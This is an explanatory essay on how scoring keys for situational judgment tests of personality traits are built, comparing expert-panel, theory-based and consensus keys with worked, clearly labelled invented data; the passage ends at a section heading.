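# Scoring keys for scenario-based trait items: who decides which answer shows a trait

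## What a scoring key does and why scenario items need one

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes situations and asks respondents to choose or rate possible responses. Employers, armed forces and medical schools use SJTs to select applicants. Whetzel and McDaniel (2009), in *Situational judgment tests*, trace the format back through army tests of the Second World War to a 1920s test of social intelligence, which offered several solutions to each social situation and counted one as correct.

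More recently, psychologists have written SJTs to measure personality traits. A trait, such as conscientiousness, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, and people have it to different degrees. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires on which people describe themselves. Mussel, Gatzka and Hewig (2018), in *Situational Judgment Tests as an Alternative Measure for Personality Assessment*, tried an SJT instead, partly because people can easily fake a self-description. On such a test, respondents say what they would do on a particular evening with a particular deadline, rather than how conscientious they are. The tester then infers the trait from their answers using a scoring key, the rule that gives each response option, or each rating of it, a number of points.

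### One item and its key

*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prints a machine translation of one item from a test that Mussel and colleagues wrote in German. In the item, you are giving a presentation to your department when two colleagues suddenly start laughing and whispering to each other, and you have to say what you would do.

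- **A.** Wonder whether you said something funny, and look down to check your clothes.
- **B.** Lose your thread and have to look at your notes.
- **C.** Carry on with the presentation.
- **D.** Pause briefly and ask the two colleagues whether anything was unclear.

A scenario item consists of a situation and its response options. In this item, A and B score 1 point, and C and D score 0. The points indicate self-consciousness, a facet (narrow component) of neuroticism, one of the five broad traits called the Big Five.

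The key is a function from options to points: k(A) = k(B) = 1 and k(C) = k(D) = 0. Each item has its own function, and a respondent's score for a trait is the sum of their points on all its items. Mussel and colleagues wrote 22 items for each of five facets. Every item has two high options and two low ones, so a self-consciousness score can range from 0 to 22.

A higher score on this scale means more of a trait that most people would probably prefer less of, so it is not an achievement. The score also leaves out some differences between people. The speaker who glances at her clothes and the speaker who loses his thread both get 1 point, although B describes the bigger disruption.

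### How the response format changes the key

Mussel and colleagues ask respondents for a single choice, so their key needs only four numbers per item. Other formats collect more from the respondent, and their keys have to cover all of it.

Some SJTs ask for two choices, either the best and worst responses or the ones the respondent would be most and least likely to make. With four options, that allows twelve answers. One simple rule subtracts the points for the "least likely" option from the points for the "most likely" one. On the presentation item, a respondent who marks A as most likely and C as least likely gets 1 − 0 = 1, and one who reverses those choices gets 0 − 1 = −1. A respondent who marks A as most likely and B as least likely gets 1 − 1 = 0, but would have earned a full point under the single-choice key.

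In other tests, respondents rate every option, say from 1 to 5. Four options then allow 625 patterns of answers, too many to list, so the key is a formula. Lievens and Schäpers (2020), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, describe two kinds. In one, the tester adds up or averages the ratings, with the low options counting in reverse. Ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 3 for A to D would give (4 + 3) − (2 + 3) = 2. In the other, respondents score higher the closer their ratings are to those of knowledgeable people. If those people's rating for D is 4, a respondent's rating of 2 is two points away.

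Ratings add a complication, because people differ in how they use a scale as well as in what they think. Whetzel and McDaniel report a simulation by Cullen and colleagues on a college-admissions situational judgment test (SJT) with a seven-point scale. The researchers changed every 1 and 2 to a 3, and every 6 and 7 to a 5. Scores rose by 1.57 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people spread around the average), a very large gain from a change that requires no judgment. This is probably because the target rating is an average of many people's ratings, which seldom falls at the end of the scale.

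### Effectiveness and trait level

The points on a scenario item can measure either how effective a response is or how much of the trait it shows. Lievens and Schäpers call these effectiveness scoring and trait scoring. Their example of effectiveness scoring comes from a teamwork test by Stevens and Campion. Several co-workers argue over who should do an unpleasant routine task, and the options are to let the supervisor decide, to set up a rotating schedule, to let the earliest arrivals choose, or to pick someone at random and stick with that choice. The rotating schedule is the correct answer because experts reasoned that a team should share such chores fairly, so a respondent who chooses it gets credit for knowing what works.

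On the presentation item, asking which response is best gives a different answer from asking which response shows self-consciousness. A speaking coach would presumably prefer C or D and regard A and B as lapses, while the key for self-consciousness scores A and B highest. Reversing the coach's ranking would not give us the trait key either. D may be a graceful or a clumsy way to handle the interruption, but that doesn't settle whether self-conscious people are the ones who do it.

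A theory by Motowidlo and colleagues does link the two. They argue that people hold "implicit trait policies", beliefs about how effective it is to act in ways that express a trait, and that these beliefs follow people's own traits. An agreeable person should rate agreeable responses as more effective than a disagreeable person would. They tested this with correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship. At +1, a person's standing on one measurement exactly predicts their standing on the other; at 0, there is no straight-line relationship; below 0, high values on one tend to go with low values on the other. Whetzel and McDaniel report that, in a sample of 96 students, such beliefs correlated .39 with the students' own extraversion and .30 with their agreeableness, but only .15 with their conscientiousness.

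If the theory holds, one set of ratings can yield two different measurements, depending on the scoring key. Comparing the ratings with those of experts measures the respondent's knowledge of what works, while adding them up by the trait level of the options measures the respondent's leaning towards the trait. The weak result for conscientiousness suggests that the second use is safer for some traits than for others.

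### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Anyone who can add can check the key to an arithmetic test, but scenario items offer no such check. Whetzel and McDaniel point out that test writers frequently construct them so that no body of knowledge defines a correct answer. In *Scoring situational judgment tests*, Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues (2006) found no consensus on the best way to score them after decades of use, and built 11 different keys for a single video-based test.

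When points stand for effectiveness, a response can only be scored against a particular goal. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) includes a military item in which a squad on a field exercise is too tired to put up its tent, and it may rain. The squad leader can promise light duty to the first four volunteers, let everyone sleep without tents, tell the squad that they will all put the tent up together, or express sympathy but insist that it go up. Three of these responses should get the tent up. The best one depends on the squad and on whether tonight's sleep matters more than the leader's authority next week. Researchers could in principle try each response on a few hundred squads and observe the results, but someone would still have to choose which outcome to count.

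Even that experiment is unavailable for trait level, because nobody can observe self-consciousness directly and compare it with the option. A scorer can consult the definition of the trait and the behaviour of people who seem to have a lot or a little of it, but these may support different answers about a given option. The wording of D, for example, fits both a low and a high level of self-consciousness. Questioning two colleagues in front of a whole department takes some nerve, which fits a low level. But a speaker who stops for the laughter has noticed it and perhaps minded it, which fits a high level.

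The points therefore have to come from experts (an expert key), the respondents' answers as a group (a consensus key), data that link options to an outside measure (an empirical key), or the language model that wrote the options (a generator key).

### "Would" and "should"

Even when the key stays the same, the wording of the question can change what the score measures. "What should you do?" tests what respondents know, whereas "What would you do?" asks about their habits. McDaniel and colleagues pooled eight sets of results in which people had answered the same items under both instructions. Whetzel and McDaniel report that scores under "should" correlated .28 with cognitive ability and .21 with conscientiousness, while scores under "would" correlated .17 and .33. Because the items were the same, the difference must come from the instruction.

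Trait tests usually use the "would" wording for this reason. The other wording might make the presentation item useless, because hardly anyone believes a speaker ought to lose the thread. Nearly all respondents would choose C or D and score 0, and an item on which everybody gets the same score cannot tell people apart.

A drawback of the "would" wording is that respondents can claim habits they do not have. Peeters and Lievens gave a "would" test about student life to one group under honest conditions and to another with instructions to fake. The fakers scored .89 standard deviations higher, and their test scores correlated .09 with their grades, against .33 in the honest group. It is less clear how far this applies to real selection. A large college-admissions study cited by the National Research Council found no difference in average scores between the two wordings, though its test covered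 interpersonal skills and applicants elsewhere may behave differently.

### Checking the scores

Researchers check the scores a key produces in a few standard ways, and Li and colleagues used each of them. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write eight new self-consciousness items with the same pattern of two high and two low options, and gave the items to 443 adults.

Internal consistency is how well the items of a test agree with one another, so that people who score 1 on some items tend to score 1 on the rest. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and was .75 for these eight items. Retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two sittings of the same test, and it was .58 for the 80 people who came back after two weeks. Both figures measure reliability, which is how steady a measurement is. A reliable measurement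 can still be wrong, like the reading on a bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many.

Validity concerns whether the scores mean what the tester takes them to mean. Convergent validity is the correlation with another measure of the same trait. The eight items correlated .68 with the self-consciousness scale of the NEO-PI-R, a standard personality questionnaire. Criterion validity is the correlation with a criterion, which is an outside measure that researchers check the test against, such as job performance or a questionnaire score. Among 130 students, self-consciousness on the SJT correlated .25 with a depression questionnaire. Correlations this low are normal for criteria. McDaniel and colleagues found an average of .26 between SJTs and job performance across 118 results.

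A low alpha does not always mean that a test is unreliable. SJTs for personnel selection often combine several skills in one score, so there is little reason to expect their items to correlate strongly. The National Research Council cites work by Catano and colleagues, who found 56 alphas with an average of .46. In their own studies, alphas were similarly low, but retest correlations were .82 over two weeks and .66 over three months. This explanation applies less to trait tests, because their makers claim that all the items measure one thing.

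Convergent correlations also don't show whether the situations in the items matter. Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity of construct-driven situational judgment*, split the test by Mussel and colleagues into two parallel halves. They gave 158 people one half as written and the other with every situation deleted, leaving only "What would you do?" and the options. The average correlation with the questionnaire was .45 with the situations and .46 without them. Much of the information about the trait apparently lies in the wording of the options, to which the key attaches its points, since an option such as losing one's thread sounds self-conscious in any situation.

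### What should option D score?

All of these figures describe whole tests, and a test can do well on them even if a few of its options are doubtful. Suppose 100 people answer the presentation item and fill in a self-consciousness questionnaire. The questionnaire scores are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the group, so a score of +0.60 is 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

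**Invented data: 100 respondents on the presentation item**

| Option | Respondents who choose it | Their mean self-consciousness on the questionnaire | Points under the published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check your clothes | 20 | +0.60 | 1 |
| B. Lose your thread | 10 | +0.90 | 1 |
| C. Carry on | 45 | −0.50 | 0 |
| D. Ask the two colleagues | 25 | +0.06 | 0 |

A, B and C fit the key, but D fits less well. People who choose D score almost exactly average, well above those who carry on and well below those who check their clothes, yet the published key groups them with those who carry on.

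The correlation between item points and questionnaire scores does not help much in deciding whether option D should score 0 or 1. Under the published key, D scores 0, so 30 people score 1 and 70 score 0, and the correlation is .46. If D scores 1 instead, 55 people score 1 and 45 score 0, and the correlation is .45. The change is trivial for the test as a whole, but it alters the score of one in four respondents. Someone who goes by the wording of the option and someone who goes by the questionnaire means may well disagree about whether D should score 0 like C, 1 like A and B, or something in between.

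## Keys set by experts

Test developers usually settle a doubtful option such as D by asking people who know the subject. They can have a panel of experts rate existing options, or they can start from a theory, decide what level of the trait each option should show, and write the option to fit. Mussel and colleagues wrote the options for the presentation item from a theory, but panels are more common for SJTs in general.

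### How a panel builds a key

*Literature Summary*, by Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy (2019), describes how expert panels work at the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO), which builds SJTs for clients such as the US Department of State. They wrote it for the US Air Force, which was considering adding an SJT to its promotion system. HumRRO's experts judge how effective each answer is, but most of the steps also suit a panel that judges how much of a trait each answer shows.

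The developer first chooses the judges. HumRRO recommends at least 15 for each item, with varied perspectives, practical experience with the situations and some familiarity with the people who will take the test. These are rules of thumb, because there is little research on what makes a good judge. For tests that require knowledge of psychological theory, Sullivan and colleagues recommend psychologists.

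The judges then need a definition of the trait and a rating scale, say from 1 ("someone very low in self-consciousness would do this") to 5 ("someone very high would do this"). A useful definition distinguishes the trait from similar ones. If self-consciousness means unease about how one appears to others, a speaker who worries about missing the last train is anxious but not self-conscious.

HumRRO often drafts seven to ten options for an item that will end up with four or five, and has the judges rate them all. It often asks them to pick the best and worst options as well, because the option that most judges call best does not always have the highest mean rating. Suppose six of ten judges rate one option 7 and the other four rate it 3, while all ten rate another option 6. Six judges prefer the first option, but its mean is 5.4, lower than the second option's mean of 6.

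The developer then uses the mean and spread of the ratings to decide which options to keep. The table gives a hypothetical example for the presentation item, with only five judges for brevity.

**Invented data: five psychologists rate the options for self-consciousness, from 1 to 5**

| Option | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check your clothes | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
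| B. Lose your thread | 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.6 | 0.55 |
| C. Carry on | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| D. Ask the two colleagues | 1, 4, 2, 4, 2 | 2.6 | 1.34 |

Three judges read option D as poise and two as discomfort, so its mean falls near "moderately self-conscious" even though no judge gave it a 3. A developer who drops every option with a standard deviation above 1 would drop D and either write a replacement or leave it unscored.

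The developer can use the remaining means directly as points, which gives B slightly more credit than A. The developer can also split them at the middle of the scale, so that A and B score 1 and C scores 0, as in the published key. When respondents have to pick the most and least effective options, HumRRO keys one option for each. It often requires that the top option's confidence interval (the range in which its true average probably lies) not overlap the runner-up's. A and B would fail this test, since five judges are too few to establish that 4.6 is really higher than 4.2.

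Dropping disputed options makes the key cleaner but can make a trait test easier to fake. The remaining options are the ones everyone reads the same way, including applicants. If fifteen psychologists all see at once that losing one's thread shows self-consciousness, an applicant who wants to seem calm will probably see it too and can avoid that answer.

### How reliable the panel's ratings are

The standard deviation describes disagreement about one option. To describe a panel's agreement across a whole set of options, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the options. Call the variance (the squared standard deviation) due to the options V, and the variance due to the judges' individual errors E. The reliability of a single judge's ratings is then

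r₁ = V / (V + E)

If V is 1 and E is 2, r₁ is 1/3, or .33, so two thirds of the variation in one judge's ratings is noise. Averaging several judges' ratings cancels some of that noise. With n judges, the error variance of the mean is E/n, so four judges reduce it from 2 to 0.5. The reliability of their mean rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or .67.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result without requiring V and E:

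rₙ = n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

The Spearman-Brown formula can also be used to estimate the reliability of one judge from the reliability of several judges' averaged ratings. Suppose the averaged ratings of four judges have a reliability of .66. The reliability of one judge is then .66 / (4 − 3 × .66) = .66 / 2.02, or about .33. A reader who took .66 as the reliability of a single judge would think each judge about twice as reliable as they are.

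With judges of this quality, a panel needs nine members for the reliability of the mean to exceed .80 and 19 for it to reach .90. HumRRO's minimum of 15 would give .88, so that rule of thumb looks sensible even for a task that individual judges do poorly.

Versions of the intraclass correlation differ in what they count as error. If one judge rates every option a point higher than the others do, a version for absolute agreement counts the gap as error, while a version for consistency ignores it. The gap doesn't affect a key that uses only the order of the options, but it could change one that splits the options at the midpoint of the scale.

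The coefficient also depends on which options the judges see. If V were 4 instead of 1, a single judge with the same error would have a reliability of .67. Mediocre judges will therefore produce a high coefficient if the set contains only obviously high and low options.

A more serious problem is that the Spearman-Brown formula assumes judges make their errors independently. If they all misread an option in the same way, because they trained in the same department or the definition was vague, averaging their ratings does not remove the error, which even appears as agreement. The formula estimates how closely another panel of the same kind would reproduce the key, not whether the key is correct.

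### Distance scoring

When respondents rate every option for effectiveness, the panel's mean ratings can serve as targets. Distance scoring measures how far each respondent is from them. If x is the respondent's rating of an option and m is the panel's mean, the raw distance is

distance = Σ |x − m|

where Σ means adding up over all the options and the vertical bars mean ignoring the sign. Some developers square the differences instead, which penalises large misses more heavily. In either case, a smaller distance is a better score.

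Suppose a panel rates the options of the presentation item for effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, and three respondents do the same.

**Invented data: three respondents scored against a panel's effectiveness ratings**

| | A | B | C | D | Raw distance | Standardised distance | Matches when dichotomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | | | |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.79 | 4 of 4 |
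| Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.79 | 2 of 4 |
| Cara | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | undefined | depends on how 3 counts |

Cara scores better than Ben on raw distance, even though she rates all the options the same and he puts them in roughly the right order, preferring C and D to A and B. A respondent who stays in the middle of the scale is never very far from an averaged key. This probably also explains the large gains that Cullen and colleagues simulated by removing extreme ratings.

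Ben's problem is that he rates everything generously and uses only the top two points of the scale. Psychologists call the average of a person's ratings their elevation, and the spread of the ratings around that average their scatter. In a 2011 article that Sullivan and colleagues summarise, McDaniel and colleagues argued that both largely reflect habits in using rating scales, which add noise unrelated to the criterion. Their remedy is to standardise each person's ratings before comparing them with the key:

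z = (x − the person's mean rating) / the standard deviation of the person's ratings

Everyone's ratings then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so elevation and scatter cannot affect the score. Only the pattern remains, meaning which options a person rates higher than others and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The panel's means go through the same conversion. Ana's and Ben's ratings both become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so they get the same score. According to Sullivan and colleagues, this correction also reduces differences in average scores between demographic groups.

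Standardising discards some information. Ben may really believe that checking one's clothes in the middle of a talk is a good response. If so, the correction hides his disagreement with the panel. Four ratings are too few to tell a belief from a habit, so testers standardise over a person's ratings on the whole test. The method also fails for anyone who, like Cara, gives every response the same rating, because it would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

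A cruder correction is to dichotomise both the ratings and the key, labelling each value "effective" or "ineffective" depending on which side of the midpoint it falls. Respondents get a point for each match. This removes the difference between a 4 and a 5 and much of the effect of scatter, but it does little to correct elevation. Ben still loses two points because all his ratings are above the midpoint.

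Developers can also change the key and leave the ratings alone. Sullivan and colleagues give a formula by Waugh and Russell that "stretches" the key away from the middle of the scale:

stretched value = midpoint + c × (panel mean − midpoint)

With c = 1.3, the panel's means for A to D become 1.7, 1.05, 4.95 and 4.3. Cara's distance grows from 5.0 to 6.5 while Ben's stays at 6.0, so she no longer gains by refusing to choose. Any value that falls outside the scale is set to the nearest end point. On a seven-point scale with c = 1.5, for example, a mean of 1.60 becomes 0.40, which is then raised to 1. If this happens to several options, c is too large.

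Distance scoring is less useful for trait tests. The usual alternative is to subtract the ratings of the low options from those of the high ones, but response habits affect this score too. On an item with two of each, the subtraction cancels out elevation but not scatter. Ana would get (1 + 1) − (5 + 5) = −8 for self-consciousness and Ben (4 + 4) − (5 + 5) = −2, even though they put the options in the same order. Standardising their ratings would give them both −4.

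### Keys that authors write from theory

A panel judges options after they are written, but authors who work from theory choose each option's trait level before writing it. Mussel and colleagues did this for all 110 of their items, so each item has two high and two low options by design.

The situation must also give people a reason to show the trait. Schäpers and Freudenstein explain that such tests draw on trait activation theory, which holds that people express a trait when a situation contains relevant cues. In the presentation item, the cue is the laughter. A speaker facing an attentive audience would have little reason to look self-conscious.

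Mussel and colleagues' scores correlated between .41 and .70 with the matching facets of a personality questionnaire. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 17% to 49% of their variation. The SJT also predicted several related outcomes as well as a self-report questionnaire did. *Development and validation of a HEXACO situational judgment test* (2019) reports that a test of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model, a rival to the Big Five, predicted outcomes about as well as self-reports but less well than descriptions by other people.

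Correlations of .41 to .70 show that the authors gave most of the points to the right options, because a key that was wrong about half the options would give correlations near zero. They are much weaker evidence that any single option is scored correctly. In the invented data on the presentation item, changing D's score from 0 to 1 moved the correlation by only .01. The correlations also depend on factors other than the key, such as how reliable both measures are, so the facet with .41 does not necessarily have the worst key.

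Theory-based keys are rare outside personality testing. Sullivan and colleagues say this is because few situational judgement tests are based on a theory, and those that are tend to have obvious best answers. In *Measuring Teachers’ Social-Emotional Competence*, Aldrup, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) still used a theory-based key for a test of how well teachers handle their own emotions and their relationships with pupils. They argued that theory explains why a response is effective, whereas agreement with experts only shows that experts favour it.

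One test presents teachers with a difficult classroom situation and four possible reactions, which they rate from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective). The key classifies each reaction as very effective, very ineffective or ambiguous, based on research on emotion regulation and teacher-pupil interaction. Teachers earn one point for rating a very effective reaction 5 and half a point for rating it 4. For a very ineffective reaction, a rating of 1 earns one point and a rating of 2 earns half a point.

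Aldrup and colleagues first accepted any rating from 2 to 4 as correct for ambiguous reactions, but these items worked poorly, so they scored comparisons instead. A teacher gets one point for rating an ambiguous but fairly good reaction at least two steps above a very ineffective one, and half a point for rating it one step above. The researchers still had to remove two situations and 20 of these comparisons, which correlated too weakly with the rest of the test. Theory was a good guide to scoring extreme reactions but much less help with those in the middle, where option D seems to belong.

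To check the key, Aldrup and colleagues gave the test to 13 school psychologists, who earned 79% of the possible points on emotions and 72% on relationships. The researchers took this as evidence of substantial overlap between the theory and expert opinion. The result is less impressive given that trainee teachers averaged about 75% and 66% on the full set of items. Working teachers, who had 13 years' experience on average, scored only 67% and 61%. The groups took the test under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that teaching experience brings people's answers closer to the theory.

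### Does expertise improve a key?

Experienced judges are expensive, and developers often make do with whoever is available. HumRRO has found that keys from ordinary job holders closely resemble those from experts, but Sullivan and colleagues advise using a larger group when the job holders are novices.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows why a larger panel can make up for less skilled judges. If a single novice's ratings have a reliability of .20, the average of 30 novices has a reliability of .88, the same as the average of 15 judges with individual reliabilities of .33. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the 30 novices share a misconception about what calms an angry customer, their average rating will be highly reliable but still reflect that misconception.

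In *Can You Crowdsource Expertise?*, Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues (2021) compared expert keys for three situational judgment tests with keys from crowds of paid online workers. The crowd and expert keys correlated between .88 and .94.

Even keys that correlate this closely can classify some options differently, because the correlation doesn't depend on where the cut-off falls. Suppose experts give four options mean ratings of 2.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 5.0, while a crowd gives them 1.8, 2.8, 2.9 and 4.9. The two sets of ratings correlate .99. But if the key counts every option rated above 3 as effective, the middle two are effective by the experts' ratings and not by the crowd's. A crowd could therefore replace the experts more safely in a key that uses the mean ratings than in one that sorts options into right and wrong.

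Similar keys can differ in how well they predict job performance. Suppose people's scores under two keys correlate .94, and scores under the first key correlate .25 with job performance. Mathematically, the correlation between scores under the second key and job performance could be anywhere from about −.10 to .57. Real differences between the keys would be far smaller than this range allows, but measuring them requires performance data.

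Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, compared three keys for an SJT of cross-cultural competence: one built from crowdsourced novices, one from job holders and one from highly trained and experienced experts. They tested how well each key predicted outcomes in a year-long study of 350 people. The experts' key predicted best, and adding it to the job holders' key improved prediction. The researchers cautiously report "some support" for a meaningful gain and suggest that the extra cost may be worthwhile where selection errors are expensive.

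The two studies suggest that a crowd can recover most of an expert key and that the part it misses is sometimes worth having. Cross-cultural competence may also be a subject that favours experts. Many people have dealt with a quarrel among colleagues, but far fewer have negotiated in a culture whose rules they did not know, and averaging a crowd's answers cannot produce knowledge that none of its members has.

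### Expertise about traits

Both studies concern effectiveness, and their results may not carry over to keys for trait level. The arithmetic of averaging certainly does, but the relevant expertise is different. A sergeant with twenty years' service may know which order will get a tent put up, but that experience does not obviously help with judging whether the soldier who gives the order is conscientious or merely domineering.

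Psychologists who study personality should have an advantage over untrained judges when an option could reflect any of several similar traits. Looking down to check one's clothes could reflect self-consciousness, vanity or a liking for neatness, and a judge needs a clear idea of all three to say which is most likely. The advantage is probably small for an option such as losing one's thread, since people describe one another's personalities all the time without training. To test this directly, researchers could have psychologists and a crowd rate the same options for trait level, and then compare respondents' scores under each key with questionnaires and with descriptions by people who know them. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Martin-Raugh and colleagues set out to do this.

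The choice of judges might also change what a test measures. Quinn (2009) set out to examine this possibility in *Source of Expertise in Scoring Key Development*. If the theory of implicit trait policies is right, a panel of unusually agreeable experts will overrate agreeable responses. Respondents who match that panel would then get some of their points for being agreeable. Asking judges to rate trait level instead of effectiveness should reduce the problem, because a judge can recognise a response as agreeable without approving of it.

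Even the best psychologists are rating the wording of an option, but the key has to fit the people who choose it. Suppose fifteen of them agree that option D, questioning two laughing colleagues, takes nerve. The option would pass every check on the panel's ratings and score 0. If the people who choose D have average self-consciousness, as in the invented data above, the key would score one respondent in four too low. The respondents' own answers could reveal this error, but adding more judges would not.

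## Keys set by what most respondents answer

To make a consensus key, the developer gives the test to a large group and awards more points to answers that are closer to what the group as a whole answers. This costs almost nothing, because it needs no judges and the developer collects the answers anyway. It also lets developers score questions on which no one is an obvious expert, such as how much a driver should slow down after a family row about money.

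### Three consensus rules

The share rule, also known as proportion scoring, gives each answer points equal to the share of the group that gave it. The mode rule gives 1 point to the most common answer and 0 to every other answer. The third rule is distance scoring with the group's mean rating as the target instead of a panel's. It works only for ratings, while the other two also work when respondents pick a single option.

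**Invented data: 100 people rate one response from 1 to 5 (mean 3.65)**

| Rating | People who gave it | Share rule | Mode rule | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | .05 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 10 | .10 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 20 | .20 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 45 | .45 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 20 | .20 | 0 | 1.35 |

A rating of 4 scores highest under all three rules, but the rules score the other ratings differently. The share rule gives 3 and 5 equal points because the same number of people chose each. Distance scoring gives 3 a much higher score than 5 because the mean is below 4. The mode rule gives 3 and 5 the same score as 1.

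All three rules let respondents' own answers influence the target they are scored against. The effect is tiny in a group of hundreds, but De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2016), in *Scoring method of a Situational Judgment Test*, removed it from their distance scores by excluding each applicant's own ratings from that applicant's target.

### Why a crowd might know the answer

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, give the main argument for consensus keys. It is an argument about knowledge, and it runs roughly like this:

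1. Some answers are better than others, and people learn which ones through experience.
2. Each respondent has had only some of the relevant experiences, so each knows part of the truth and gets the rest wrong.
3. Different people have had different experiences, so their errors are independent.
4. Averaging cancels independent errors and keeps the knowledge people share, so the mean of a large group approaches the view of experts.
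5. People who know more make smaller errors, so their answers lie closer to that mean.

The last step lets a tester use agreement as a measure of knowledge. Legree and colleagues support it with Romney and Weller's result that the correlation between two people's answers is the product of each person's correlation with the truth. If Ana's answers correlate .8 with the truth and Ben's correlate .5, their answers correlate .40 with each other. The answers of two people at Ben's level correlate only .25. Ana agrees with Ben more than another person at his level would, so a tester who doesn't have the right answers could still tell that she knows more.

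Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how quickly accuracy improves as the group grows. If each person's answers correlate r with the truth, the reliability of one person's answers is r². The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the group's mean answers, and the square root of that reliability is their correlation with the truth. With r = .5, the mean answers of 20 people correlate .93 with the truth, and those of 100 people correlate .99.

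Legree and colleagues compared expert and consensus keys for four tests. In the table, "keys" is the correlation between the two groups' ratings of the options, and "scores" is the correlation between people's results under the two keys.

| Test | Experts | Other respondents | Keys | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | a small panel | 193 | .72 | .88 |
| Skills of senior enlisted soldiers | 88 | 1,891 | .89 | .95 |
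| Emotional intelligence (the MSCEIT) | 21 | 2,112 | .91 | .98 |
| Military leadership | 50 lieutenant colonels | 355 cadets | .96 | above .995 |

They had expected the keys for the first test to correlate between .40 and .60, and planned to pick out the better respondents step by step until the key improved. The actual correlation of .72 persuaded them that this selection was unnecessary, especially as they estimated that perfectly reliable ratings would have correlated .95.

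The leadership test allows a closer look at the fifth step. The colonels had served for 18 years on average and the cadets had barely started, yet the two groups' mean ratings were almost the same. Individual cadets differed more from those means than individual colonels did. Even the top quarter of cadets averaged .73 on the test, against .82 for the colonels. Experts and novices appear to give the same ratings on average, with novices varying more around that average, as the argument requires.

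The bottom quarter of cadets were a worse source for the key. Their means still correlated .85 with the colonels', but where the colonels rated one option two points above another, these cadets rated it only about 0.6 points higher. Guessing shrinks these differences because the guesses cancel out, leaving means near the middle of the scale.

### When the premises hold

The first premise is safest where common practice determines what is correct. Legree and colleagues imagine someone writing a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster published his dictionary. Professors at Oxford would have been poor judges of what "hickory" meant in Virginia, but a survey of colonists would almost certainly have given the right meaning. The premise is least safe for matters of opinion, where two camps may disagree and the mean may represent neither.

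For this kind of key to work, respondents must also have had a chance to learn about the subject. Most adults have driven in the rain, but students who have not taken a chemistry course cannot supply the key for its exam. In one of two driving tests that Legree and colleagues describe, soldiers said how much a driver should slow down in 14 conditions, including snow, worn tyres and a head cold. Across both tests, soldiers who answered more like the group had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between .11 and .20 in size. These correlations are small, but few measures of knowledge or ability predict crashes better.

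It is harder to check whether respondents' errors are independent, and a crowd can share a mistake just as a panel of experts can. Several language models trained on much the same text may also agree on an answer because they share a mistake.

On hard questions, the share rule can score a wrong answer above the right one, even when respondents err independently. If 30% of respondents recognise a subtle emotion in a photograph and 50% choose a plausible wrong answer, the wrong answer scores .50 and the right one .30. Critics of the MSCEIT objected that a general consensus might fail to identify the people who understand emotions best. According to *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), the test's developers responded by recommending a consensus among experts, so that an answer chosen by 81% of the experts scores .81.

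The first premise of Legree and colleagues' argument fails for trait items that ask "What would you do?", because respondents are not trying to find a right answer. One person says she would very likely stay late to finish a report, another says he very likely would not, and both may be describing themselves accurately. By that argument, the difference between their answers is error, but it is what a trait test is meant to measure, and averaging cancels it out.

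### Typical answers and trait levels

With the invented data for the presentation item, the share rule gives .20 points for checking one's clothes (A), .10 for losing one's thread (B), .45 for carrying on (C) and .25 for questioning the two colleagues (D).

Options A and B both show high self-consciousness, but A now scores twice as much as B because more people chose it. C scores highest, although the people who chose it are the least self-conscious. The points correlate −.50 with the questionnaire, compared with +.46 under the published key, so reversing their sign would give a serviceable measure of self-consciousness.

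That success is luck. Most people in this group are fairly calm speakers, so the typical answer happens to be a calm one. The next table shows what happens when the typical answer changes. Two groups rate how likely they are to stay late to finish a report. For simplicity, assume that a higher rating always means a more dependable person.

**Invented data: the share rule in two groups of 100**

| Rating | Group 1: people | Group 1: points | Group 2: people | Group 2: points |
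|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unlikely) | 10 | .10 | 5 | .05 |
| 2 | 20 | .20 | 5 | .05 |
| 3 | 40 | .40 | 10 | .10 |
| 4 | 20 | .20 | 30 | .30 |
| 5 (very likely) | 10 | .10 | 50 | .50 |

In group 2, where the typical answer lies at the dependable end, the points correlate .95 with the ratings. In group 1, where the typical answer lies in the middle, the correlation is exactly zero because the most and least dependable people both score .10, while people in between score .40. The mode rule and distance from the mean would fail in the same way.

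A consensus key measures how typical a person's answers are. Typicality tracks a trait only if the typical answer lies at one end of the trait. The tester cannot tell whether it does, or which end it is, just from the share of respondents who chose each option. Both may also vary by option and by group of respondents.

### The dependability study

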